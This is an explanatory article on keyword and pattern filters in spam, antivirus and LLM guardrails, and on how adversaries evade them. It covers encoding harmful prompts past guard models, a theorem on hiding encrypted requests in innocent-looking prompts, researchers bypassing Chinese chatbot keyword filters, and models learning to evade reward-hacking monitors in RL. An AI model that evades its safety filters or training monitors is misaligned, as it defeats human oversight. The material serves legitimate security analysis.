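# How brittle surface-pattern filters shape what adversaries and models learn to do

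## What a surface-pattern filter is and where it is used

A surface-pattern filter blocks text or code because of its form. It looks for a listed word, a run of characters or a string of bytes, without working out what the text means or what the program does. Email providers use such filters against spam, antivirus companies use them against malware (software written to steal or do damage), and social media platforms use them to enforce bans on words. Companies that run language models apply them to what people type and what the models answer, and some developers also run them over the text a model learns from.

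All of these filters make mistakes, and many of the mistakes are easy to find. Someone can get an advertisement past a list of forbidden words by rewording it. How much these mistakes matter depends on whether a person or a model can find and exploit them.

### The main kinds

The simplest surface-pattern filter is the exact blocklist, which blocks any text containing a listed word or phrase. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers one to customers who build on the language models it hosts. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, a customer can list up to 10,000 entries of at most three words each, and the service blocks exact matches in prompts and answers.

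A regular expression is a short pattern that can match many different strings. *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues) quotes one from SpamAssassin, a free and widely used spam filter: `/V(?:agira|igara|iaggra|iaegra)/i`. The vertical bars mean "or" and the final `i` makes the rule ignore capitalization, so it matches "Vagira", "vigara", "VIAGGRA" and "Viaegra". It does not match other misspellings or the correct spelling, "Viagra".

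With a weighted word score, each word or pattern carries a number of points, and the filter blocks a message when the total reaches a threshold. People can set the points by hand, or a program can learn them by counting. Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, give a common formula for the second method:

P(word) = (s/S) / (s/S + h/H)

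Here s is the number of spam messages that contain the word, out of S in the training collection, and h is the number of legitimate messages that contain it, out of H. A word found in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 10 of 1,000 legitimate ones gets a value of 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 0.95. The filter then combines the values of all the words in a message into one probability. These values depend only on how often each word appeared in the spam and legitimate training messages, not on a handwritten blocklist. Two words for the same thing can therefore get very different values, as Karlberger and colleagues point out.

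Antivirus programs identify known malware by signatures, which are fixed strings or patterns. In ClamAV, an open-source antivirus engine, a signature can be a hash computed from the whole file. According to ClamAV's *File hash signatures*, a hash signature stops matching if a single byte of the file changes. ClamAV's *Body-based Signature Content Format* sets out the format for another kind of signature, a fragment of the malware's bytes with wildcards where the bytes may vary. Such a signature still matches if other parts of the file change.

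### How a classifier differs

The usual alternative to a surface-pattern filter is a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to detect harmful text. A guard model is a classifier that runs alongside a language model and labels its prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. In principle, a classifier can distinguish a question about how the police catch poisoners from a question about how to poison someone, even though both mention poisoning.

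In practice this is a difference of degree. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) paired each of 150 harmful prompts with a harmless one that used the same sensitive words for an innocent purpose, such as defensive programming. A language model with standard safety training refused 98.67% of the harmful prompts and 94.67% of the harmless ones, so on that test it behaved almost like a word list. A version trained to depend less on single words refused 98.00% of the harmful prompts but still refused 32.67% of the harmless ones. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines a similar weakness in guard models, which can rely too heavily on stock phrases of refusal.

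Some classifiers do much better. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports an F1 score of 92.91 out of 100 on XSTest, a test that focuses on harmless prompts with alarming words. F1 combines the share of harmful items that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Whether a filter contains a neural network is therefore a poor guide to how brittle it is. It is more useful to measure how often its verdict changes when the words change but the meaning does not, and how often its verdict stays the same when the meaning changes but the words do not.

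### A worked example

Most of SpamAssassin's rules are regular expressions, and each rule has a score. The program adds up the scores of the rules that a message matches. According to SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, it treats the message as spam if the total equals or exceeds a threshold. The default threshold is still 5.0 in version 4.0.2.

An invented filter of this type has five rules. An advertisement arrives with the subject line "LOSE WEIGHT FAST" and the text "Our miracle pill is 100% guaranteed. Click here." The seller then changes the subject line to "Slimmer by summer" and the text to "Our tablet works or you get your money back. Click here." On the same day, a clinic sends its patients a message with the subject line "REMINDER" and the text "Tuesday's talk is for anyone who wants to lose weight. No miracle diets! Click here to book."

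| Rule | Advertisement | Reworded advertisement | Clinic's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject line all in capitals | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Contains "lose weight" | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Contains "miracle" | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Contains "100% guaranteed" | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Contains "click here" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Total** | **7.0** | **0.9** | **5.2** |

The filter blocks the advertisement but passes the reworded version, which sells the same pill on much the same terms. It also blocks the clinic's message, where the word "miracle" counts 1.2 points against it even though the sentence warns people against miracle diets.

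The clinic's message is a false positive, a harmless item that the filter blocks. The reworded advertisement is a false negative, a harmful item that the filter lets through. SpamAssassin's *FP%/FN% Percentages* defines the false positive rate as the share of legitimate messages that the filter blocks, and the false negative rate as the share of spam messages that it misses.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose that eight messages arrive in all. Four are spam, with scores of 11.2, 7.0, 4.1 and 0.9, and four are legitimate, with scores of 5.2, 3.3, 1.5 and −0.5. (A score can fall below zero because some rules subtract points for signs of ordinary mail.)

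| Threshold | Legitimate messages blocked | Spam messages let through |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 5.0 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 8.0 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The filter misses the reworded advertisement at every setting in the table. If the operator changed only the threshold, it would have to drop to 0.9 to catch the advertisement, and the filter would then block three of the four legitimate messages.

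The right threshold depends on which error does more harm. For most people, a false positive is much more serious, according to jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy*, because losing a legitimate email is worse than receiving an extra advertisement. SpamAssassin's developers call a threshold of 5.0 "quite aggressive" in the manual and suggest 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider with many customers. They advise against deleting spam automatically, but say that anyone who insists should delete only messages that score about 15.0 or higher.

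Real error rates are lower than those of the toy example but far from zero. In *stats-set1*, a file of test results that comes with SpamAssassin 4.0.2, the program flagged 2.75% of about 207,000 legitimate messages and missed 13.9% of about 418,000 spam messages at a threshold of 5.0. The average spam message scored 10.8 and the average legitimate one −0.1. But the legitimate messages flagged by mistake averaged 13.6, more than the average spam message, so a somewhat higher threshold might have cleared fewer of them than expected.

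### Why people keep using them

Speed is one reason to use a surface-pattern filter. A program can search a short text for a list of words in well under a millisecond on an ordinary processor. The learned guard models compared in *RealGuard* (2026) took from about 27 milliseconds, for a small new model, to 792 milliseconds, for a larger, older one that writes out its reasoning. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points out that external guard models also need dedicated graphics processors and delay every request, partly because a guard cannot check an answer until the language model has finished writing it.

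Cost is another reason to use surface-pattern filters. On the European price list in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, word filters and regular-expression filters are free, while a content filter that runs on a model costs about €0.26 per 1,000 units of text, each of up to 1,000 characters. That is affordable for a small business but adds up for a service with millions of users. AI companies weigh this cost too. When Anthropic accidentally leaked the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, in March 2026, developers found a regular expression that flags swearing and phrases such as "this sucks". It blocks nothing and seems only to count frustrated users. In Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the independent developer Alex Kim called the method "computationally free" and said that a language model would be costly at that scale.

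Pattern filters are also predictable. A customer's own word list gives the same verdict on the same text until the customer edits it. By contrast, AWS updates the models behind its other safeguards from time to time without any action by the customer, and recommends in *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* that customers keep testing them. When a pattern filter goes wrong, someone can find out why. By default, SpamAssassin writes the total score, the threshold and the names of the matching rules into each message's header, a list that a neural network doesn't provide. The clinic's system administrator could therefore see within a minute that "miracle" was part of the problem.

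Keyword lists are also convenient for regulators, because an inspector can count the entries. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services in effect since November 2025, lists keywords as one accepted way to screen both training data and user input. For models that run on a user's own device, it calls for technologies such as keyword libraries to check the output. A reference appendix calls for at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least weekly.

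### Four places around a language model

Understanding some of these uses requires a rough idea of how developers build a language model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes in stages. In pretraining, the model goes through an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and predicts each next piece. When it makes errors, the training program adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. Pretraining takes weeks or months and yields a base model with broad knowledge.

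Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions in some field. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a person or program gives each one a score, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-reward answers more likely.

A developer can put a filter in four places around such a model: the prompt, the response, the training text and the training reward. Filters on the prompt and the response work while people are using the model. In AWS's service, a user whose prompt matches gets a prepared message instead of an answer. If the prompt passes, the service checks the model's response and replaces it or masks part of it if it finds a match. A filter on the training text removes documents that contain listed words before training begins. With a filter on the reward, a detector, or monitor,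 checks each answer during reinforcement learning, and the training program takes points off the answers that the detector flags.

A user who gets the prepared message can rephrase the prompt and try again. If the filter is on the response, the user can ask for the same answer in a different form. The model does not adapt in either case, because its weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use it. Spammers, malware writers and social media users are in the same position as this user, because they can see or guess what got through.

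When a filter affects the reward, the model itself adapts to it. Training makes any answer that escapes the penalty more likely, whether it is a good answer or a disguised bad one. This requires no intention on the model's part. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors.

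Usually nothing adapts to a filter on training text. The documents already exist, and most of the people who wrote them never considered the filter. The model gets no reward for recovering what the filter removed, although it may still learn some of it from the remaining text. The exception is someone who plants documents on the web hoping that a developer will train on them, which gives them a reason to study the filter.

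The same measured error rate can therefore have different implications for a filter's future performance. A word filter that misses 14% of the unwanted documents in one batch of training text will probably miss about the same share in the next batch from the same sources. If a spam filter misses 14% of this month's spam, the senders who got through will carry on as before, but those it blocked have a reason to change what they write.

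## Why rewording or encoding a message defeats a filter that reads only its form

When a filter blocks a message, the sender can usually find another way to say the same thing. "Half price", "50% off" and "pay for one, take two" all describe much the same bargain. The person who writes the filter lists some of these wordings, but readers understand nearly all of them, including new ones, so the sender only has to find one that readers understand and the list omits.

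To be useful to its sender, a message must get past the filter and still be readable. A message too garbled to read will pass the filter, but it won't sell anything. A sender can often write the same message in many ways that meet both conditions.

### Counting the spellings

Suppose a filter blocks the word "coupon", and readers will accept four written forms of each letter, such as the plain letter, an accented version and two lookalikes from other alphabets. The sender can choose a form for each of the six letters independently, so there are 4^6 = 4,096 possible spellings. A blocklist containing only "coupon" catches one of them. Even a list of 10,000 entries, the most that AWS allows, can hold every spelling of only two such words.

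A regular expression does much better. It can list the four permitted characters for each position, so one short pattern covers all 4,096 spellings. The difficulty is that the pattern covers only the characters its author thought of, not that there are too many spellings. A single unlisted character anywhere in the word gets it past the filter. If readers also accept a fifth form of each letter, the pattern matches only 4,096 of the 5^6 = 15,625 possible spellings, about 26%.

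Normalisation is a tidier solution. Before the filter searches, a program rewrites variant forms into one standard form, for example by replacing every accented or lookalike "o" with a plain "o". This takes a table of characters instead of a list of spellings. "Coupon" has five different letters, each with three variants, so fifteen entries turn all 4,096 spellings back into "coupon". The same entries work for any other word that uses those letters. Covering the fifth form of each letter takes five more entries.

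Normalisation can also remove differences that matter. Deleting all spaces helps a filter that blocks "coupon" catch "c o u p o n", but it also turns "news of a coup on Tuesday" into "newsofacoupontuesday", which contains the blocked word. Ignoring word boundaries when matching letters causes the same problem. In April 1996, AOL's profanity filter prevented people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscenity.

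### Paraphrases and wider patterns

Normalising characters does not help a filter catch a message that avoids the blocked word. "Show this text at the till and pay a fifth less" describes a coupon without using the word, and every letter in it is already in standard form. A programmer can build a table of lookalike characters because their number is limited, but there are too many ways to word a discount offer to list them all.

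The filter's author can widen the pattern to catch paraphrases, but this soon blocks innocent messages. For example, the moderator of a forum that bans coupon advertising might first filter the word "coupon", then add "voucher" and finally "less".

| Post | "coupon" | plus "voucher" | plus "less" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad: "Coupon for cheap shoes, message me" | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Ad: "Voucher for cheap shoes, message me" | passed | blocked | blocked |
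| Ad: "Quote my name and pay a fifth less" | passed | passed | blocked |
| "The airline gave us a voucher for the delay" | passed | blocked | blocked |
| "Has anyone else had less rain this year?" | passed | passed | blocked |
| "I spend less time here than I used to" | passed | passed | blocked |

The widest pattern catches all three advertisements but also blocks all three harmless posts. The tradeoff would probably be worse on a real forum, where advertisements make up a smaller share of posts. If people write 10,000 harmless posts a day and 1 in 100 contains "less", adding that word to the pattern blocks 100 of them and catches perhaps a handful of advertisements. An advertiser can still get past the pattern by writing "pay only four fifths".

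This happens because a paraphrase usually swaps a rare, telltale word for common ones that ordinary messages also use. The moderator could spare the two harmless posts that contain "less" by requiring "pay" and "less" to appear together, but an advertiser could then evade the filter by dropping either word.

### Encoding and the gap in ability

Encoding changes the form of a message more than paraphrasing does. Moving every letter of "coupon" one place along the alphabet gives "dpvqpo". Someone who knows the rule can undo it by hand, but a normalisation table can't, because "p" stands for "o" in this message and for itself in ordinary text.

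A filter could try all 25 possible alphabet shifts on every message with little computation. But if the sender can assign the 26 letters in any order, there are 26! possible orders, or about 4 × 10^26, far too many to try one at a time. This kind of cipher is still not very secure, since puzzle fans solve it for fun by looking at short words and counting letters. Solving it does take some knowledge of the language and more work than searching for a word, though, and a simple filter doesn't attempt it.

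A message meant for people can only be encoded so heavily, because few people will decode an advertisement to read it. A language model, however, can quickly decode a message and follow the instructions in it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), external filters have to be smaller and faster than the model they protect, which leaves a gap in power that attackers can exploit. A strong model can therefore decode some text that its filter cannot.

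In practice, guard models can be much smaller than the most capable language models. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) note in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion weights, while models such as GPT-5 and Gemini are much larger. In a small test of two older guards, many harmful prompts got through even in plain text, and encoding them raised the share that got through in nine of the ten combinations of guard and encoding.

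A filter that blocks anything that looks encoded would still miss messages hidden in text that doesn't. The main result of Ball and colleagues concerns these hidden messages. Such a filter would also annoy programmers, who have good reasons to paste encoded-looking text into a chatbot, though a cautious company might accept that.

### A theorem about weaker filters

The theorem, which Ball and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, begins with a source of innocent prompts, G. One can think of G as a program that imitates honest users. Its prompts must be varied enough that there are a great many possible ones. The theorem then establishes that there exist a language model M′ and a second source of prompts, G′, which runs about as fast as G, with the following properties:

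- Prompts from G′ make M′ produce harmful output.
- If time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can distinguish the prompts of G′ from those of G.

A useful filter has to let innocent prompts through, so it must also let through any harmful prompts it can't distinguish from them.

A time-lock puzzle is a problem that someone can set quickly but that takes a much larger, chosen amount of computation to solve. Quanta Magazine compares it to a box that opens only after a certain time. The version in the proof goes back to Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, who introduced it in 1996. The setter picks two secret prime numbers, p and q, multiplies them to get n, and picks a random number r. The solution is

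r^(2^t) mod n

The solver starts with r, squares it t times and keeps only the remainder after division by n. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so extra processors don't help much. The setter knows p and q and can take a shortcut by replacing the enormous exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

In a small example, p = 7, q = 11, n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The setter divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, finds a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16 directly. With numbers this small, the shortcut saves little work, and the solver would soon notice the cycle. When n is hundreds of digits long and t is in the billions, the setter still needs little computation, but the solver must do billions of squarings.

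Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut of their own. The assumption rests on decades of experience, and it fails for any n that someone can factor, because p and q reveal the shortcut. Factoring has advanced quickly in 2026. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude to factor an 896-bit number of this type. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents then made 1,024-bit numbers easier to attack. Numbers of 2,048 bits or more remain secure against ordinary computers, so for now the puzzle only needs a larger n. A large enough quantum computer would break this version, but cryptographers have built other time-lock puzzles on a problem they expect to withstand quantum computers. The theorem also assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions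 that are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

#### How the proof works

The proof relies on hiding a puzzle in the randomness of ordinary text. A language model picks each next word partly at random, so the same model writes different prompts from different random numbers. Ball and colleagues devised a way to generate text so that anyone with the model can recover the random numbers from the finished text.

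Suppose a program picks a certain word with probability 3/4, using two coin flips to decide. Three of the four possible results lead to that word, so a reader who sees it can't tell which of the three came up. The method carries this uncertainty into the choice of the next word, where it replaces some of the new coin flips. Given a long enough text, a reader can work out the results of the original flips.

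G′ replaces the random numbers with a time-lock puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution as the key. After some further processing, both parts look random to anyone who hasn't had time to solve the puzzle. The resulting prompt might be an everyday request for a poem. M′ recovers the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. If nothing decrypts properly, as with almost every prompt from G, M′ answers the visible request normally.

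A fast filter that could pick out the prompts of G′ could also distinguish a puzzle from random numbers without solving it, which the assumption rules out. This holds for any fast filter, not just a word list. The visible request is harmless, so even a guard model that judged its meaning perfectly would pass it.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on the model's output. This result holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model, because the harm is revealed only by a later computation that is longer still. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of clients. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts before passing them on, as normalisation does, provided the hidden message can survive the edits the filter is allowed to make.

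#### What the theorem leaves open

M′ is an artificial model, built with a special mode for recovering and obeying hidden requests. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) concede in an earlier version of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that it "may exhibit contrived behavior". The theorem doesn't establish that any commercial model has such a mode, so the "always" in Quanta Magazine's headline is too strong.

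Even a single counterexample is reasonable grounds for concern, because an outside body that imposes a filter without seeing a model's internals needs one that works for every model, and the counterexample shows that no such filter exists. Security flaws can also look artificial until someone exploits them. In 2016 an attacker stole more than $60 million through a weakness in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. These arguments count against relying on an external filter alone, but they don't establish how often filters fail.

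The theorem has little bearing on ordinary misuse, because someone who types a harmful question in plain words hasn't hidden anything, and even a filter that uses little compute may catch it. The proof also doesn't cover every filter that uses less compute than the model. In the formal version, if the model takes about t steps for each piece of text, the result applies to filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1. If ε were 1/2 and t were a trillion, t^ε would be roughly a million steps. A filter that uses a tenth as much compute as the model isn't covered. Ball and colleagues go further than their proof when they conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability.

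### Keyword filters on five Chinese chatbots

Many filters in use fail for much simpler reasons. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) examines five chatbots whose operators must by law keep certain political content out of their answers: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Kimi (Moonshot AI), Qwen (Alibaba) and Doubao (ByteDance).

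The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 politically sensitive queries, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They sent all 240 versions to every service five times between March 9 and 16, 2025. A program typed the queries into the ordinary web page, in a new chat each time. The researchers also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the service to see at what point a block occurred.

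All five services blocked some queries before the model began to answer, and some answers while the model was writing or afterwards. The chatbots could also search the web before answering. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes blocked a query after the search results had arrived, and Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped before sending any results.

| Service | Queries blocked at least once, of 240 | Most common place |
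|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 (78%) | Output, 79% of its blocks |
| Kimi | 117 (49%) | Output, 53% |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) | Output, 62% |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) | Input, 74% |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) | Input, 89% |

The researchers chose the queries to set off the filters, so these percentages don't measure how much ordinary conversation the services block. The differences between services are more informative. Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many of the queries as Doubao, even though all five companies operate under the same national rules.

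When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a query at the input, it did so in all five attempts. Qwen, for example, blocked 33 queries this way. Output blocking was much less consistent. Of the 349 cases in which a service blocked the output for a query at least once, only 29 (about 8%) had a block in all five attempts.

This is probably because an input filter receives the same text every time, while the model words its answer differently on each attempt, and only some answers contain a forbidden expression. The exceptions fit this explanation. "Who is the leader of China?" is hard to answer without naming Xi Jinping, and DeepSeek blocked its own answers to that question in at least four of five attempts in each language. Qwen's model once gave a plain, factual answer to the same question, and the service replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content.

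To find what triggered the input filters, the researchers took the names and other sensitive terms from each blocked query and sent them without the rest of the sentence, alone and in every combination. Every query blocked at the input, or by Baidu-Chat before its search results, contained at least one combination that triggered the filter by itself. By changing the form of sensitive words, the researchers eventually got a relevant answer to every query that the input or output filters had blocked.

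This is strong evidence of keyword matching, though not quite proof, since a badly trained classifier might also react to bare words. The comparison between languages also supports keyword matching, because a filter based on meaning should treat translations alike. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked exactly the same queries at the input in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty at the input in English, yet usually answered both in full in Chinese.

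The study describes the five services as they were in March 2025, and all of them have changed since. A smaller check in February 2025, from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, found the same consistency at the input, so the pattern did not depend on the researchers' location.

The companies probably use such crude filters because they could lose their permission to operate, and a word list does the same thing every time. Training a model to avoid a topic gives less predictable results. Ablove and colleagues found that when a model itself declined to answer a question, it did so in only about three of five attempts on average. When asked in Simplified Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang lost his post, Qwen once described a normal staff rotation and four times cited the official account and reports of an affair.

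Training can still suppress information that no outer filter blocks. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the full DeepSeek-R1 model through its official API and found few outright refusals. But the final answers often left out information that appeared in the model's written reasoning, especially when prompts mentioned the Chinese government or called for collective action. A user who gets a question past the word filter may still receive an incomplete answer.

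## What drives attackers to adapt to a filter

A sender whose message gets blocked can usually find another wording. Often someone studies the filter and picks a change that gets past it. The wording can also change without anyone studying the filter, because people keep sending what gets through and drop what doesn't.

### Picking the cheapest change that passes

Suppose a filter blocks a message x. The sender can replace it with another message x′ at a cost c(x, x′). This evasion cost is everything the sender gives up by making the change: effort, clarity, and sales to readers who no longer understand the offer. If getting through is worth V, the sender picks the x′ that maximises

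V × pass(x′) − c(x, x′)

where pass(x′) is 1 if the filter lets x′ through and 0 if it doesn't. Game theorists call this a best response, because it is the best the sender can do against that particular filter.

Suppose getting an advertisement for fake pills past the filter is worth 10 to the seller. Respelling the pill's name costs 1 because it puts off a few readers. Selling a legitimate product instead costs 12 in lost profit.

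| Option | Value of passing | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the advertisement unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respell the name | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Sell a legitimate product | 10 | 12 | −2 |

The seller respells the name. If the operator then adds normalisation that undoes the respelling, the seller will look for the next cheapest change, perhaps a paraphrase that costs 4 and leaves a gain of 6. The filter stops this seller only when every version that passes costs at least 10. If passing were worth 15, the legitimate product would bring in 3, but respelling would still bring in more, at 14.

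When a spammer changes a spelling to evade a filter, the main drawback is usually a weaker sales pitch. The effort matters less, because the spammer can work out the spelling once and use it in a million messages.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned this reasoning into a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier moves first, with a spam filter trained as if nobody would tamper with the mail. Adversary then finds the lowest-cost disguise for each spam message, and uses it only if the gain from getting through exceeds the cost. Classifier responds with a new filter that takes the disguises into account. Each player knows the other's costs and payoffs, and Adversary also knows the weight the original filter gives every word. Dalvi and colleagues concede that players are unlikely to know all this in practice, but think each can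 make a rough guess.

An adversary tries to find the smallest set of edits that brings the score under the threshold. The weight-loss advertisement in the earlier SpamAssassin example scored 7.0 against a threshold of 5.0. No single edit would have been enough, because the highest-scoring rule added only 1.8 points. But putting the subject line in lower case (1.5) and dropping "miracle" (1.2) would have brought the score down to 4.3, and the seller could have kept "lose weight", "100% guaranteed" and "Click here".

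Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary word-counting filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the attacker could add up to 20 words to each message, the same filter missed all 481. When the attacker could only replace words with synonyms, it missed 408.

The filter that allowed for disguises did far better. For each message, it estimated the probability that a spammer had edited a different message into that form. It missed 93 spam messages when Adversary added words and 164 when it used synonyms. These are best-case figures, because the filter had an exact model of how Adversary chose its edits, while Adversary still chose them to beat the original filter.

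With more rounds, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Adversary added innocent-looking words to its spam, the retrained filter treated those words as signs of spam, and Adversary dropped them. The words then looked innocent to the filter again, so Adversary went back to using them.

### Setting the bar with evasion in mind

The designer of a filter can also plan for evasion from the start. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and Contestant sees the rule and may change his features before Jury applies it. Both know how much effort or money each change takes. In the basic version Jury also knows who deserves to pass, while in a more realistic version it has only labelled examples.

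Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so he makes a change only if it costs less than 2. Jury wants to classify people correctly by what they were like before they changed anything. The solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Jury picks the rule that works best once Contestant has made his best response to it. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

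Suppose an admissions office scores applicants, and only those with an honest score above 5 are good enough. Each applicant is willing to fake up to 2 points to get in. If the office sets the bar at 5, applicants with honest scores between 3 and 5 will fake their way in. If it sets the bar at 7, applicants between 5 and 7 can pad their scores enough to get in, and those below 5 can't. If all who can do so pad their scores, the office makes no mistakes, although many of the applicants it admits have cheated a little. But an applicant with an honest score of 6 who refuses to cheat is rejected.

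This would be a strange way to run a spam filter. The clinic in the earlier example doesn't know it has to adjust its wording, and nobody would want every legitimate sender to disguise their mail to get it past the filter.

Suppose the model gives every position an effort level, and a change takes the new position's level minus the old one's, or no effort if the new level is lower. The admissions example works this way, with the score as the effort level. Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can then do as well as possible by looking only at each position's effort level. A feature that anyone can change without effort gets no weight, however well it predicted the answer before people knew about the rule. Word filters often do the opposite by giving weight to exact spellings, which are among the easiest things to change.

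For more complicated cost functions, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all large cases. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a local optimum, roughly a rule that no small adjustment would improve, is also intractable in general unless the problem classes P and PLS are the same, and most researchers believe they are different. These are worst-case results, so a designer may still find a good rule for a particular filter.

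### Selection without foresight

Spam can adapt without any of this calculation. Suppose senders use two versions of an advertisement, A and B. The filter catches 90% of A and 10% of B, but the senders don't know which one it catches more often. At first, only 1% of the messages are B. In each round, senders copy the messages that got through until they have as many as before.

For every A that gets through, a B is nine times as likely to do so. The odds of B, meaning its share divided by A's share, therefore grow ninefold each round:

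odds after t rounds = (1/99) × 9^t

| Round | Share of B | Messages the filter catches |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 89% |
| 1 | 8% | 83% |
| 2 | 45% | 54% |
| 3 | 88% | 20% |
| 4 | 99% | 11% |

The filter now catches 11% of the messages instead of 89%, even though nobody has changed the filter or edited a message. The drop comes from selection pressure, because the filter removes most of the A messages and B messages become the majority.

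The calculation assumes that there are many messages, that senders copy each version in proportion to how many copies of it got through, that no new versions appear, and that the filter stays the same. If there were only 100 messages, B would start as a single message, and there would be a one in ten chance that the filter would catch it and end the process. Dalvi and colleagues mention evolutionary game theory, which uses similar assumptions, but consider it a poor fit for a contest between one classifier and one adversary. It fits better when thousands of senders copy one another's templates.

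B spreads more slowly if the changes that get it past the filter also make it sell less. Suppose B sells half as well as A once delivered, and senders copy each version in proportion to its total sales. The odds of B then grow 4.5-fold per round instead of ninefold, and its share reaches 48% after three rounds instead of 88%. If B sells less than a ninth as well, its share shrinks even though it gets past the filter much more often.

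How quickly one type of message replaces another depends on the ratio of their survival rates, so an accurate filter can strongly favor a type it catches only slightly less often. If a filter catches 99% of type A and 98% of type B, B survives at twice the rate of A and grows from 1% to more than half of the messages in seven rounds. If it catches 50% of A and 49% of B, the difference is still one percentage point, but the same change takes more than 230 rounds.

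Selection can only spread versions that already exist. New ones may come from typing errors, senders trying things out, or a program that makes random changes. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, tested several detectors of malicious PDF files against an existing program of this kind. The program, which uses no knowledge of how the detector works, randomly changes a malicious file, checks which variants still do harm, keeps those the detector scores as least suspicious, and repeats this for up to 20 generations.

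Using random variation and selection, the program got 84 of 100 malicious files past one detector and 98 past a newer version meant to be harder to evade. But it got none past a detector that recorded only whether each feature was present, not how much of it there was. Retraining the first detector on files that had evaded it raised the number it stopped from 16 to 96.

A similar process can take place inside a language model when its training rewards answers that a detector misses.

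### Learning a filter from its verdicts

Both kinds of adaptation depend on feedback. A sender who never finds out which messages the filter blocked can't choose a better version or copy the messages that got through.

An attacker can learn a lot about a filter from a few verdicts. Suppose a filter blocks any message with more than a certain number of links, and the limit is between 0 and 1,000. A sender who tries 500 links, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range will find the limit in about ten attempts. The researchers who tested the five Chinese chatbots also worked out the trigger terms from verdicts alone.

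Filters that combine thousands of features are harder to learn this way. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied senders who can't see inside a filter but can test which messages it blocks. They recognized that such a sender only needs to find one message that passes and serves the sender's purpose almost as well as the best one that would, which doesn't require learning the whole filter.

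They proved that this is feasible for linear filters, which add up fixed weights as SpamAssassin does. The number of test messages the sender needs grows at a manageable (polynomial) rate with the number of features. If the features are quantities that the sender can adjust freely, the sender can get as close as desired to the smallest change that evades the filter. If the features are yes-or-no, such as whether a word is present, and every change counts equally, the sender can evade the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. This is true even though determining whether a particular word can ever affect the verdict may be intractable.

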